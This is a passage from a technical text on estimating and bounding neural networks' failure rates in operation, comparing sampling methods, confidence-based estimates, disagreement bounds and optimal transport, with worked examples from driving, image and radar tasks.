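They tested the method on MNIST digits and compared its mean squared error with that of random sampling. The variance of an estimate from a random sample is inversely proportional to the sample size, so an error ratio of 0.5 means that the method needs about half as many labels for the same precision. For three intact networks, the ratios were 0.379, 0.372 and 0.198. For three networks trained on data in which two digits, such as 8 and 0, had exchanged labels, the ratios were 3.263, 3.836 and 2.919, so the method needed around three times as many labels as random sampling.

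The damaged networks had learned their errors as if they were correct, so they presumably made many of them with high confidence. A short calculation shows how costly that is. If the failure rate is the same in all three groups, the variance relative to random sampling is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} = 3.25,$$

which is close to what Li and colleagues measured. The method puts few labels in the largest group, and it pays for this when confidence says nothing about failure. Operational testing is most necessary when a network may have become unreliable, which is also when its confidence deserves the least trust. Confidence is also missing from networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a class.

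### Cross-entropy sampling

Li and colleagues therefore use the activations of the last hidden layer, the layer just before the output. They argue that these activations determine the prediction but remain more stable than the prediction when the inputs change. Their method, cross-entropy sampling, chooses operational cases whose activation histograms resemble those of all the operational cases:

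1. Divide the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 equal bins and compute its histogram over all the unlabelled operational cases.
2. Choose 30 cases at random as the initial sample.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five cases from the rest.
4. For each group, compute how well the sample would match the operational histograms if the group joined it. Add the group with the best match.
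5. Repeat the previous two steps until the sample has the planned size, then label it and take the plain share of failures.

A sample of 100 takes 14 rounds. The measure of the match is the cross-entropy, averaged over the $m$ neurons:

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j} h_i^{op}(j)\,\ln h_i^{sample}(j).$$

Cross-entropy differs from the average KL divergence only by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. The operational shares are outside the logarithm here, so the measure penalises a sample that leaves out a bin common in operation. Unlike reshaping, cross-entropy sampling picks cases from operation, so it does not need the covariate shift assumption, but it needs the activations of each case, not only the histograms.

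Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments. In most of them, they drew 50 samples at each size from 35 to 180. Besides networks for MNIST, they used networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image and networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. To imitate a change in operation, they covered parts of the driving images or altered their lighting, and lowered the resolution of the photographs.

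| Experiments | Mean squared error relative to random sampling |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 intact networks | 0.588 to 0.708 |
| MNIST, 3 networks trained with swapped labels | 0.380 to 0.499 |
| Steering, original images, 2 networks | 0.588 to 0.592 |
| Steering, covered or relit images, 4 experiments | 0.375 to 0.526 |
| ImageNet, original photographs, 2 networks | 0.471 to 0.567 |
| ImageNet, low resolution, 2 networks | 0.436 to 0.470 |
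| Only 100 or 300 operational cases to choose from, 4 experiments | 0.375 to 0.594 |

The method beat random sampling in every row, and swapped labels did not make it worse. Its weakest result, 0.708, came from the most accurate network, which classified 98.7% of digits correctly. Li and colleagues suggest switching to confidence for such accurate networks, but an engineer would first have to know that the network is still accurate. Safety-related networks usually have low failure rates, so a saving of 30% is probably a better estimate for them than the average of about half.

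### Whether the estimate is unbiased

Li and colleagues state that their estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals the true value. They start from the identity $\mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}[y \mid Z]]$ and observe that the cross-entropy is lowest when the sample contains every combination of bins in the same proportion as in operation. The unweighted proportion of failures in the sample then gives each combination the right weight.

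The identity is correct, but the algorithm does not meet its conditions. Ten neurons with 20 bins each have about $10^{13}$ combinations, so no sample of 100 cases can contain them in the right proportions. The algorithm instead matches each neuron separately, which Li and colleagues justify by assuming that the neurons are independent. If they are not, a sample can match every histogram and still contain too few of the dangerous combinations, like rain with a crowd in the earlier example. The identity also requires the cases chosen from each combination to be typical of it, but searching for the best group makes some cases more likely to be chosen than others.

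This can bias the result even with one neuron. Suppose 10% of operational cases fall in bin B, the network fails on 40% of those and on no others, and the budget is five labels. The true failure rate is 4%. If we ignore its random start, the algorithm compares 300 groups of five and takes one with exactly one case from bin B, since this gives the lowest cross-entropy. Bin B then makes up 20% of every sample, and the estimate averages 8%. Larger samples reduce this rounding error, but a layer with many neurons has many sparsely filled bins where it can still occur.

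In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compare eight ways of choosing operational cases. They list cross-entropy sampling among the methods with unequal selection probabilities, and say that such methods need a correction to remove the resulting bias. Cross-entropy sampling has no such correction, but they do not conclude that it is biased, and they repeat the original claim that a plain average is the right estimator.

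Their own failure counts suggest a bias, however. They tested three networks on CIFAR-100, which on average misclassified 39.2% of the operational images. Since the estimate is simply the share of failures in the sample, the average number of failures shows where it is centred:

| Labels | Random sampling | Cross-entropy sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| 200 | 39.0% | 35.2% |
| 800 | 39.4% | 33.8% |

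With 30 repetitions for each of three networks, chance would move the average for 200 labels by only about 0.4 points. The cross-entropy estimate is therefore systematically too low, by about 4 points with 200 labels and more than 5 points with 800. The bias may grow because the 30 random starting cases matter less in a larger sample. For one of the three networks, the error was larger with 800 labels than with 50. On MNIST the estimate was slightly too high, averaging 7.7% with 800 labels when the true failure rate was 7.2%.

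The ratios that Li and colleagues report are still valid for their experiments, because they measured the squared distance from the true accuracy, which includes any bias. The bias in those experiments must have been small compared with the sampling error. But an engineer cannot tell in advance whether a new network will behave like theirs or like the ones on CIFAR-100, which the method made look safer than they were. A more cautious way to use the activations is to draw the sample at random and then weight it to match the operational histograms, using the methods described for old test cases. Any bias from this weighting shrinks as the sample grows.

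### Looking for failures and correcting for the search

If the network is accurate, a sample that resembles the operational data contains few failures. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out that most of the labelling effort then goes into confirming correct outputs. Developers also want to collect failures, which they can use to improve the network.

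Unequal selection probabilities can serve both purposes. Suppose each draw selects case $i$ from $N$ operational cases with probability $q_i$. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator divides each outcome by its probability:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{y_{i_k}}{N q_{i_k}},$$

where $i_k$ is the case selected in draw $k$. A case that is twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every possible failure has some chance of selection.

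For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 operational cases look suspicious. The network fails on 20 of these and 9 of the others, a failure rate of 2.9%. If each suspicious case is five times as likely to be drawn, a failure among them is weighted by 0.28 and any other failure by 1.4. In 200 draws, the engineer finds about 16 failures, compared with about 6 under random sampling, and the variance of the estimate is 38% lower. If all 29 failures were instead among the cases that look harmless, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the engineer would find only about four failures, and the variance would be 41% higher than with random sampling.

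Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, developed this idea into DeepEST, which adapts the probabilities as it goes. It draws the first case at random. Before each later draw, it gives weight to the remaining cases whose suspicion score passes a threshold, for example those with a confidence below 0.7. With probability 0.8 it draws according to these weights, and with probability 0.2 it draws at random from all the remaining cases. If $k$ cases are already in the sample, the next one is case $i$ with probability

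$$q_i = 0.8\,\frac{\text{weight of case } i}{\text{total weight of remaining cases}} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{N-k}.$$

Each step produces an estimate by adding the corrected outcome $y_i/q_i$ to the number of failures already found and dividing by $N$. The final estimate is the average over all steps. The random draws give every case a chance of selection. They also limit the corrections, because a failing case with no weight counts at most about five times as much as it would in a random sample.

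The suspicion score can be low confidence or a distance between activations. One such distance, distance-based surprise adequacy, is the distance from a case's activations to the nearest training case of the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest training case of another class. A combined score uses both confidence and surprise adequacy. The next table gives the average number of failures found with 200 labels and, in brackets, the mean squared error of the estimate relative to random sampling, where values below 1 are better.

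| Data and network accuracy | Random sampling | Cross-entropy sampling | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 | 2.2 (1.12) | 44.6 (1.23) | 11.9 (0.13) |
| MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 | 2.0 (0.40) | 65.1 (1.58) | 24.1 (0.06) |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 33.8 (0.95) | 106.1 (1.58) | 70.8 (0.36) |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 13.0 (1.10) | 85.0 (7.24) | 24.9 (1.97) |
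| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 55.8 (1.20) | 131.2 (3.34) | 108.7 (1.45) |

Searching by confidence found by far the most failures, but it estimated the failure rate less precisely than a random sample did for every network. The combined score found fewer failures and estimated the rate much better for three of the five. Li and colleagues report that cross-entropy sampling halves the number of labels needed, but it came near that for only one network here. Each figure comes from 30 repetitions, so a ratio such as 1.12 or 0.95 could easily be due to chance, while 0.06 and 7.24 could not.

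### Later comparisons

The *DeepSample* comparison added five methods and tested all eight on nine image classifiers and two steering networks, using 50 to 800 labels. One new method, stratified sampling, sorts the cases into ten groups by a suspicion score and labels more cases from large groups and from groups whose scores vary widely. Another draws each case with a probability proportional to its score, much as in the example with 1,000 cases.

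Most of the methods estimated the failure rate about equally well. In 24 rankings by precision, covering different tasks, budgets and scores, stratified sampling was in the top three 22 times and simple random sampling 12 times. Guerriero and colleagues write that cross-entropy sampling and DeepEST never reached the top three, but cross-entropy sampling came first in one of their rankings for the steering networks.

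The methods differed more in how many failures they found. On MNIST, with 200 labels and confidence as the score, random sampling found 14.6 failures, stratified sampling 38.4, proportional sampling 69.8 and DeepEST 80.5. But DeepEST's estimates were less precise, as were those of a two-stage method that first picks a group and then a case within it. The two-stage method's estimate jumped whenever the network failed on a case with a harmless score, because the method applied a very large correction to such a failure. Guerriero and colleagues recommend proportional sampling as a compromise between finding failures and estimating their rate.

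These rankings do not carry over reliably to other networks. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) applied seven of the methods to DistilBERT, a small language model that classified reviews as positive or negative. Stratified sampling had the largest errors, while simple random sampling was among the most precise methods. Stratified sampling still found at least 70 failures with 200 labels, compared with 16 to 23 for random sampling. Some of the other failure counts need careful reading because proportional sampling can draw the same case repeatedly. With 800 draws, it recorded about 350 failures on a dataset that contains only about 141.

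In a larger study, *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested 13 selection methods on 17 models that classify program code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Scores based on the model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while scores based on its activations were more robust for estimating accuracy. The results varied considerably between tasks and models. Asgari et al. left out cross-entropy sampling because it matches the distributions of individual neurons and does not fit a comparison in which all methods share the same scores.

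Simple random sampling is therefore a strong default for estimating a safety figure. It needs no assumption about where the failures are, its error is easy to calculate, and more elaborate methods do better in some studies and worse in others. Sampling with unequal probabilities is worth considering if failures are so rare that a random sample would contain almost none, provided that the plan includes the correction from the start.

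### Detecting a changed failure rate

Labels on operational cases can also show that the network now fails more often on cases that produce the same activations as before. A reshaped or reweighted test set cannot show this, because its failures all come from the old test.

Suppose pedestrians wear dark coats in winter, no monitored neuron responds to the coats, and the miss rate at night rises from 4% to 10%. The monitored activations still show 60% of pedestrians at night, so reweighting gives a miss rate of 2.6%, while the true figure is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.2%. If the engineer labels 200 random night-time pedestrians, she should expect about 8 misses at the old rate and about 20 at the new one. If the rate were still 4%, the probability of finding 20 misses would be less than one in a thousand.

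A small sample reveals only large changes. A rise from 4% to 5% would add two misses on average, which is less than the normal variation between samples. The engineer would need about 2,500 labelled night-time pedestrians to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

The old test set shows which activation bins contained most of the failures, so the engineer can label more operational cases from those bins. The engineer can choose cases at random within each bin and weight each bin's results by its share of operational cases. If the failures have moved to other bins, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased, as long as every bin that occurs in operation receives some labels.

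## Estimating or bounding the error from the network's outputs

Other methods estimate or bound the error from the network's outputs on operational inputs. They need no new labels and leave the test set unchanged. A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

### Average confidence

Average confidence takes these probabilities at face value. With $m$ operational inputs, the estimated error rate is

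$$\hat{R}_{AC} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_k\, p_k(x_i),$$

where $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. If the average confidence is 92%, the estimated error rate is 8%.

The estimate is right if the network is calibrated on the operational data, meaning that it is correct on 90% of the inputs it classifies with 90% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Engineers can improve calibration on the test set by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same constant before the softmax. But they fit the constant to the test inputs, and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that networks calibrated on one distribution are seldom calibrated on a new one.

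After a shift, accuracy often falls further than confidence does. If a network mistakes a pedestrian in heavy rain for a road sign with 97% confidence, it has made one error, but this adds only 0.03 to the estimated number of errors. Such mistakes make the estimated error rate lower than the true error rate, and the gap tends to be largest when the network has deteriorated most.

A variant called difference of confidences estimates the error rate in operation by adding the drop in average confidence from the test set to operation to the test-set error rate. This corrects for overconfidence already present on the test set, but not for overconfidence that the shift adds.

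### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues count inputs with low confidence instead of averaging. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on the labelled test set.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of test cases with a confidence below it equals this error rate.
3. Report the share of operational inputs with a confidence below the same threshold.

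For example, suppose the network misclassifies two of ten test cases, and the confidences are as follows:

| | Confidences, from highest to lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.851 |
| Operation | 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.60, 0.58, 0.52 | 0.732 |

The threshold must leave two test cases below it, so 0.70 works. Five of the ten operational inputs fall below 0.70, so the estimated error rate is 50%. Average confidence gives 26.8% for the same inputs, and difference of confidences gives 20% + 11.9%, or 31.9%. The outputs don't show which of the three estimates is closest to the true error rate.

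The two test cases below the threshold may differ from the two that the network got wrong. The threshold only ensures that there are as many correct cases below it as errors above it, and the method assumes that this stays true in operation. Suppose the visibility of the test images is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the network is wrong on every image below 2 and right on all others, and its confidence grows with the distance from 2. The error rate is 20%, and the images whose confidence falls below the threshold are those with visibility between 1 and 3, which are also 20%. If visibility in operation is spread evenly from 0 to 5, the true error rate and the estimate are both 40%. If it is spread evenly from 0 to 2.5, the true error rate is 80%, but the estimate is 60% because many of the correct images with low confidence are missing. Garg and colleagues describe a similar failure in a small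 theoretical model, where narrowing the range of a predictive feature makes the method overestimate accuracy.

They tested the method on many image and text datasets. The next table gives the average difference between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. "Weighting by confidence" is a simple form of Mandoline that reweights the labelled cases so that their confidences have the same distribution as those seen in operation.

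| Change in the images | Average confidence | Weighting by confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural changes | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds within the same classes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
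| Objects, new kinds within the same classes | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

The threshold method gave the most accurate estimates in every row, but its errors were far larger when the classes contained kinds of animal or object that were absent from training. Even its smallest error, 0.8 points, is nearly as large as a 1% error target.

The ranking can also reverse, as it did on two sets of Amazon reviews when Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, tested changes in the subgroups that make up a dataset. The threshold method was off by 5.9 and 5.8 points, and average confidence by 3.7 and 4.2. They argue that using one threshold for all classes gives misleading estimates when some classes are harder than others and the classes' shares change.

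Garg and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift, because the same labelled cases and unlabelled inputs are compatible with different error rates. Suppose half of the machines in a test are faulty, a sensor reads "high" for 80% of the faulty machines and 10% of the healthy ones, and a classifier reports a fault whenever the reading is high. In operation, the share of high readings drops from 45% to 17%. It is impossible to tell from the readings alone whether this is label shift or covariate shift. Under label shift, one machine in ten is now faulty and the error rate is 11%. Under covariate shift, a machine with a given reading is as likely to be faulty as it was in the test, and the error rate is 17%.

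### A bound from a second classifier

An upper limit on the error rate may be more useful for safety than an estimate that is usually too low. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) obtains an upper limit by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on the test distribution and disagree with it on the data seen in operation.

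Let $D_{op}(f,g)$ be the share of operational inputs to which the network $f$ and the critic $g$ give different classes, and $D_{test}(f,g)$ the same share on the test set. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(f,g) = D_{op}(f,g) - D_{test}(f,g).$$

An error is a disagreement with the correct answer. If $y^*$ is the rule that gives every input its correct class, then $R_{op} = R_{test} + \Delta(f,y^*)$. Nobody knows $y^*$ on the operational inputs, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the critic and assume that

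$$\Delta(f,y^*) \le \Delta(f,g).$$

In words, the correct answers must not make the network look worse in operation, compared with the test, than the critic's answers do. With $n$ test cases and $m$ operational inputs that played no part in training the critic, and with hats marking values measured on these samples, the following then holds with probability at least $1-\beta$:

$$R_{op} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{test} + \hat{\Delta}(f,g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\ln(1/\beta)}{2nm}}.$$

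Suppose the network errs on 2% of the test set, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of test cases and 12% of operational inputs, a difference of 11 percentage points. With 10,000 of each and 99% confidence, the square-root term is 3.4 points, so the bound is 2% + 11% + 3.4%, or 16.4%. The bound can't be used to confirm a miss rate below 1%, because the square-root term alone is larger than that. Even with unlimited operational inputs, the term would still be 3 points with 10,000 test cases.

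The critic is a linear classifier that takes either the network's last hidden-layer activations or its logits as input. Training minimises two losses, the first of which is an ordinary classification loss that trains the critic to predict the same class as the network on the test distribution. The second loss trains the critic to disagree with the network on operational inputs. It decreases as the critic's logit for the network's predicted class falls relative to the average of the critic's other logits. Rosenfeld and Garg repeat the training with different starting points and settings and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

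The bound can be very loose because the critic is trained without the correct answers. In the day and night example, a critic that can tell night from day scores highest in training by disagreeing with the network on every pedestrian at night. It then disagrees on 60% of operational cases and 10% of test cases. The resulting bound is above 50%, while the true miss rate is 2.6%. The network detects 96% of the pedestrians at night in the labelled test set, but the bound uses only the network's overall error rate on that set.

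No one can check the assumption without operational labels, because the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is plausible because the critic was chosen to make this particular network fail and the correct answers were not. They also derive a score from the course of the critic's training. The score is roughly related to how tight the bound is, but they don't offer it as proof that the bound holds.

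The assumption is doubtful if training has made the network produce similar activations for test and operational inputs. Domain-adversarial training does this deliberately, which leaves a linear critic little basis for distinguishing the two. A similar problem can arise by accident if, for example, a pedestrian in a dark coat produces the same activations as an empty road, because no critic that uses only those activations can tell them apart. The bound may then miss the same errors as a reshaped test set.

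### The overlap-aware version

Test and operational inputs often overlap, and the critic's two training goals conflict on an input that could come from either. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that this can make the critic disagree more than necessary. They train another small classifier to tell operational inputs from test inputs, and multiply each operational input's disagreement loss by the classifier's probability that the input is operational. The critic is then trained only weakly to disagree on inputs that look like test cases.

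Their bound has the same form as before, but counts disagreement only outside the overlap. This requires the further assumption that the share of cases that lie in the overlap and that the network gets wrong is no larger in operation than in the test data.

The day and night example violates this assumption. Both kinds of scene occur in both datasets, so all the scenes lie in the overlap, and the assumption would imply an operational miss rate of at most 0.85%. The training procedure is less extreme than the theory, because a night case keeps a weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86, and the critic can still disagree on it.

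Mishra and Liu compared the methods on ten image collections used by Rosenfeld and Garg and on one set of online comments. The table covers networks without domain-adversarial training. Its last column gives the share of comparisons in which the reported error rate was at least as high as the true one.

| Method | Average distance from the true rate | Reported rate high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 9.9% |
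| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 28.6% |
| Disagreement bound, activations | 28.4 points | 100% |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 15.3 points | 98.9% |
| Overlap-aware bound, activations | 25.4 points | 98.9% |
| Overlap-aware bound, logits | 11.9 points | 93.4% |

Average confidence underestimated the error in nine cases out of ten, and the threshold method did so in seven. An estimate that was too high as often as it was too low would underestimate the error in about half of cases.

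The overlap-aware bound on logits was 3.4 points closer to the true value than the original bound, but it failed in 6.6% of the comparisons, more than the 1% that the setting $\beta = 0.01$ allows. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. Where only the overlap-aware bound failed, it was too low by 2.5 points on average. With domain-adversarial training, the original bound on logits held in only 75% of comparisons and the overlap-aware bound in 73.3%.

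### A test on maritime radar

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates of this kind on coastal radar, where a missed target can matter for safety. A radar in Yantai, China, made 71 recordings of 65.5 seconds each over three days in November 2022. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated object whose echoes the researchers added. The shift came from changes in clutter, the radar signal reflected by the waves. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and applied each to the other 70.

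They compared average confidence with an estimate based on optimal transport, which is the cheapest way of rearranging one distribution into another. Their method assigns a class $a_i$ to every operational input, under the condition that each class occurs as often as it did in training, and finds the assignment with the lowest average cost:

$$\hat{R}_{OT} = \min_{a}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1 - p_{a_i}(x_i)\big).$$

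Without the condition, every input would get its most probable class, and the result would be the error estimate given by average confidence. Adding the condition can raise that estimate but never lower it.

Suppose half of the training cases were targets. In operation, the detector classifies nine of ten inputs as clutter and one as a target, each with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 10%. The transport method has to assign "target" to five inputs, including four that the detector classified as clutter. Each of these four adds 0.9 to the total and each of the other six adds 0.1, so the estimate is 4.2 out of ten, or 42%. If five of the inputs really are targets, the detector has missed at least four, so the true error rate is at least 40%.

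A second version sets a threshold on the costs so that, on labelled cases, the share at or above it matches the known error rate. It then estimates the error in operation as the share of costs there at or above the same threshold. Using a threshold limits the effect of a few extreme outputs.

To keep the many easy recordings from hiding the few bad ones, Zang and colleagues grouped the results by the true error rate and gave each group equal weight. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

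| Method | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Weighting labelled cases by output score | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence (highest probability as the score) | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Average confidence and the threshold method greatly underestimated the error rate on the recordings where the detectors did worst. The weighting result is also a reason for caution about reshaping, because both methods rely on similar cases failing as often in operation as in the test. Matching 20 neurons might have revealed more than matching one score, but the study did not test this.

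Much of the transport estimates' accuracy comes from assuming that the class proportions are the same as in training. If the proportions change, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose only one input in ten is a target and the detector in the example above classifies all ten correctly. The estimate is still 42%, though the true error rate is zero. If eight of ten inputs are targets, as might happen in a busier area, and the detector finds five and misses three, its outputs match the training proportions exactly and the estimate is 10%, while the true error rate is 30%.

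Errors can also cancel when the proportions have not changed. If the detector misses as many real targets as it reports false ones, the totals look right. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect error patterns that preserve the class proportions.

Their result may not carry over to cameras. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, confidence optimal transport, that measures the same kind of distance to a reference distribution of classes. In Mishra and Liu's comparison, its error estimates were off by 7.0 points on average, no better than those of average thresholded confidence, and were high enough in only 25% of cases.

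### Comparison with reshaping

| | Reshaping | Average or thresholded confidence | Disagreement bound | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed from operation | activation histograms | a running sum or a single count | activations or logits of each input | class probabilities of each input |
| SPIs other than accuracy | any that the test labels allow | miss rate, if the class probabilities are calibrated | only indirectly | only indirectly |
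| Likely direction of error | towards the old test figure | error rate too low | error rate too high | either, depending on the class mix |
| Inputs unlike any test case | no match, if they fall in an empty bin | a figure without a warning | higher bound, if the critic can recognise them | responds only if the class probabilities change |

Confidence needs the least storage. If the engineer fixes the threshold before deployment, the vehicle only has to count the inputs below it.

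As published, all these output-based methods estimate or bound the overall error rate, which can be low even when the miss rate is high if pedestrians are rare. Calibrated probabilities would also give the miss rate. Suppose a classifier reports a pedestrian in 100 of 1,000 images, with an average probability of 95%, and gives the other 900 an average pedestrian probability of 1%. The expected number of images with pedestrians is 95 in the first group and 9 in the second, so the estimated miss rate is 9/104, or 8.7%. If pedestrians actually appear in 3% of those 900 images, the classifier misses 27 and the true miss rate is 22%, although the overall error rate is only 3.2%.

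This calculation does not work for a detector that outputs only boxes around the objects it finds, because a pedestrian without a box has no probability to add up. Reshaping avoids the problem because the old labels record every pedestrian. If they also record each pedestrian's distance, the engineer can recompute the miss rate for pedestrians within 30 metres.

In the earlier example, 5% of operational pedestrians are in fog. If a monitored neuron puts these cases in an empty bin, reshaping with ε = 0.01 finds no match, which at least alerts the engineer. Average confidence still gives an ordinary-looking figure. A critic that can detect fog can disagree with the network on all of these cases and add 5 percentage points to the bound, which allows for the network missing every pedestrian in fog.

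## When matching activations gives the wrong failure rate

A perfect match can still give the wrong failure rate, and the engineer cannot detect the error from the calculation. When fog puts operational images in an empty bin, by contrast, no match exists and she knows that something is wrong.

### The condition for a correct result

Let $z$ be the combination of bins in which an input puts the monitored neurons, and let $F$ be the event that the network fails on that input. The failure rate in operation is

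$$R_{op} = \sum_z P_{op}(F \mid z)\,p_{op}(z).$$

Reshaping and reweighting take their failures from the test set. Even with unlimited test cases and a perfect match of every combination, they therefore estimate the same sum with $P_{test}(F \mid z)$ in place of $P_{op}(F \mid z)$, and the remaining error is

$$\sum_z p_{op}(z)\,\big[P_{op}(F \mid z) - P_{test}(F \mid z)\big].$$

The error is zero if the probability of failure, given the matched activations, is the same in the test set and in operation. Differences in this probability could also cancel out, but an engineer has no reason to count on that.

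How demanding this condition is depends on what $z$ contains. Suppose $z$ contains the exact activations of a whole layer, and no connection in the network bypasses that layer. The later layers then compute the prediction from these activations alone, so two inputs with the same $z$ get the same prediction. The failure probability for a given $z$ can change only if the distribution of correct answers for that $z$ changes. For example, the network may predict an empty road whenever it computes certain activations, while a pedestrian is present in 1 of 100 such frames in the test and in 5 of 100 in operation.

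If $z$ contains only 20 of several hundred activations, or bins instead of exact values, it doesn't even determine the prediction. Suppose every image shows one pedestrian, and the network reports it only if a certain neuron's activation is above 1.5. The histogram for this neuron has a bin from 0 to 3. In the test set, 90% of the activations in that bin are above 1.5, so the network misses 10% of the pedestrians there. In operation, a thin mist lowers these activations slightly, and only 60% are above 1.5. The miss rate in the bin rises to 40%, but the bin still holds the same share of images.

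An engineer can guard against this by placing a bin edge at the decision threshold, or by recording how often the network predicts each class and matching those frequencies too. Neither precaution reveals a change in the correct answers for inputs that receive the same prediction.

### Different inputs with the same activations

Under covariate shift, each input keeps its probability of failure. It does not follow that each combination of activations keeps its own.

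Suppose open-road frames and frames with parked cars produce identical activations, and the network reports an empty road for both. It has missed a pedestrian in 1% of the open-road frames and 10% of the parked-car frames. If the test set contains 90% open-road frames and 10% parked-car frames, its failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If the two kinds are equally common in operation, the failure rate there is 5.5%. The failure rate for each kind is the same in both settings, and so is every activation histogram, including joint histograms of several neurons. Reshaping therefore removes no cases and reweighting gives every case a weight of 1, so both methods still return 1.9%.

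Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general formula. If $\phi$ is the function that computes the activations from the input, then

$$P_{op}(y \mid z) = \frac{\int_{\phi(x)=z} p(y \mid x)\,p_{op}(x)\,dx}{\int_{\phi(x)=z} p_{op}(x)\,dx}.$$

The probability of an answer given the activations is an average over all the inputs that share those activations, weighted by how often each input occurs. If the mix of those inputs changes, the average can change too. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the probability stays the same for arbitrary pairs of distributions only if $\phi$ is invertible, meaning no two inputs share their activations. Layers with ReLU rarely meet this requirement, because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. For example, the neuron with weights 3 and −2 from the first example outputs 0 for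 both (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 0.5).

Invertibility is a stronger condition than necessary, however. Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that, when the first distribution covers the second, covariate shift carries over to a reduced description of the input if and only if the description is statistically sufficient. The activations $z$ are sufficient if, once they are known, the input $x$ contains no further information about the correct answer $y$, so $P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid z)$.

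Even this requirement is hard to meet for clear photographs. The image determines whether a pedestrian is present, so sufficient activations would have to determine it too, for every pedestrian, including those the network misses. Some misses meet the requirement because the monitored layer still encodes the pedestrian and the error arises in later layers. But if the early layers have already lost that information, the monitored activations look like those of an empty road, and the requirement is not met.

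Under sufficiency, the estimate holds for every new mix of inputs that the test set covers. For one particular new mix, it is enough that the inputs behind each combination of activations keep their proportions. Engineers who use matching usually rely on this weaker assumption, which is plausible if the season changes and the streets stay the same, but less so if the vehicles move to a city where parked cars line every road.

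Coarse bins can break the condition by themselves, as an example from Tasche shows. A measurement is normally distributed in two classes, with means of 0 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in both, and 30% of the original cases belong to the second class. In the new setting, the measurement has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, but each value implies the same class probabilities as before. The second class now makes up 76% of the cases. With two bins split at 1, weighting the original cases to match the bins' new shares gives an estimate of only 60%, because the new cases in the upper bin lie further above the border than the old ones did. If the second class stands for failures and the measurement for an activation, the two-bin histogram underestimates the failure rate by 16 percentage points. Narrower bins would close most of this gap.

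Tasche points out that label shift, by contrast, survives any such reduction, because if the inputs belonging to each answer keep their distribution, so do their activations. But matching activations is the wrong correction for label shift. In the earlier example of faulty machines, matching on the sensor reading gives an error rate of 17%, when the true rate is 11%. The engineer should instead calculate the share $q$ of faulty machines from the share of readings in operation that are high, which is 17%. A high reading occurs for 80% of faulty machines and 10% of healthy ones, so 0.8$q$ + 0.1(1 − $q$) = 0.17, which gives $q$ = 0.1. The classifier errs on 20% of faulty machines and 10% of healthy ones, and weighting these rates by the shares of faulty and healthy machines, 0.1 and 0.9, gives the correct 11%.

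### Measuring and finding the loss

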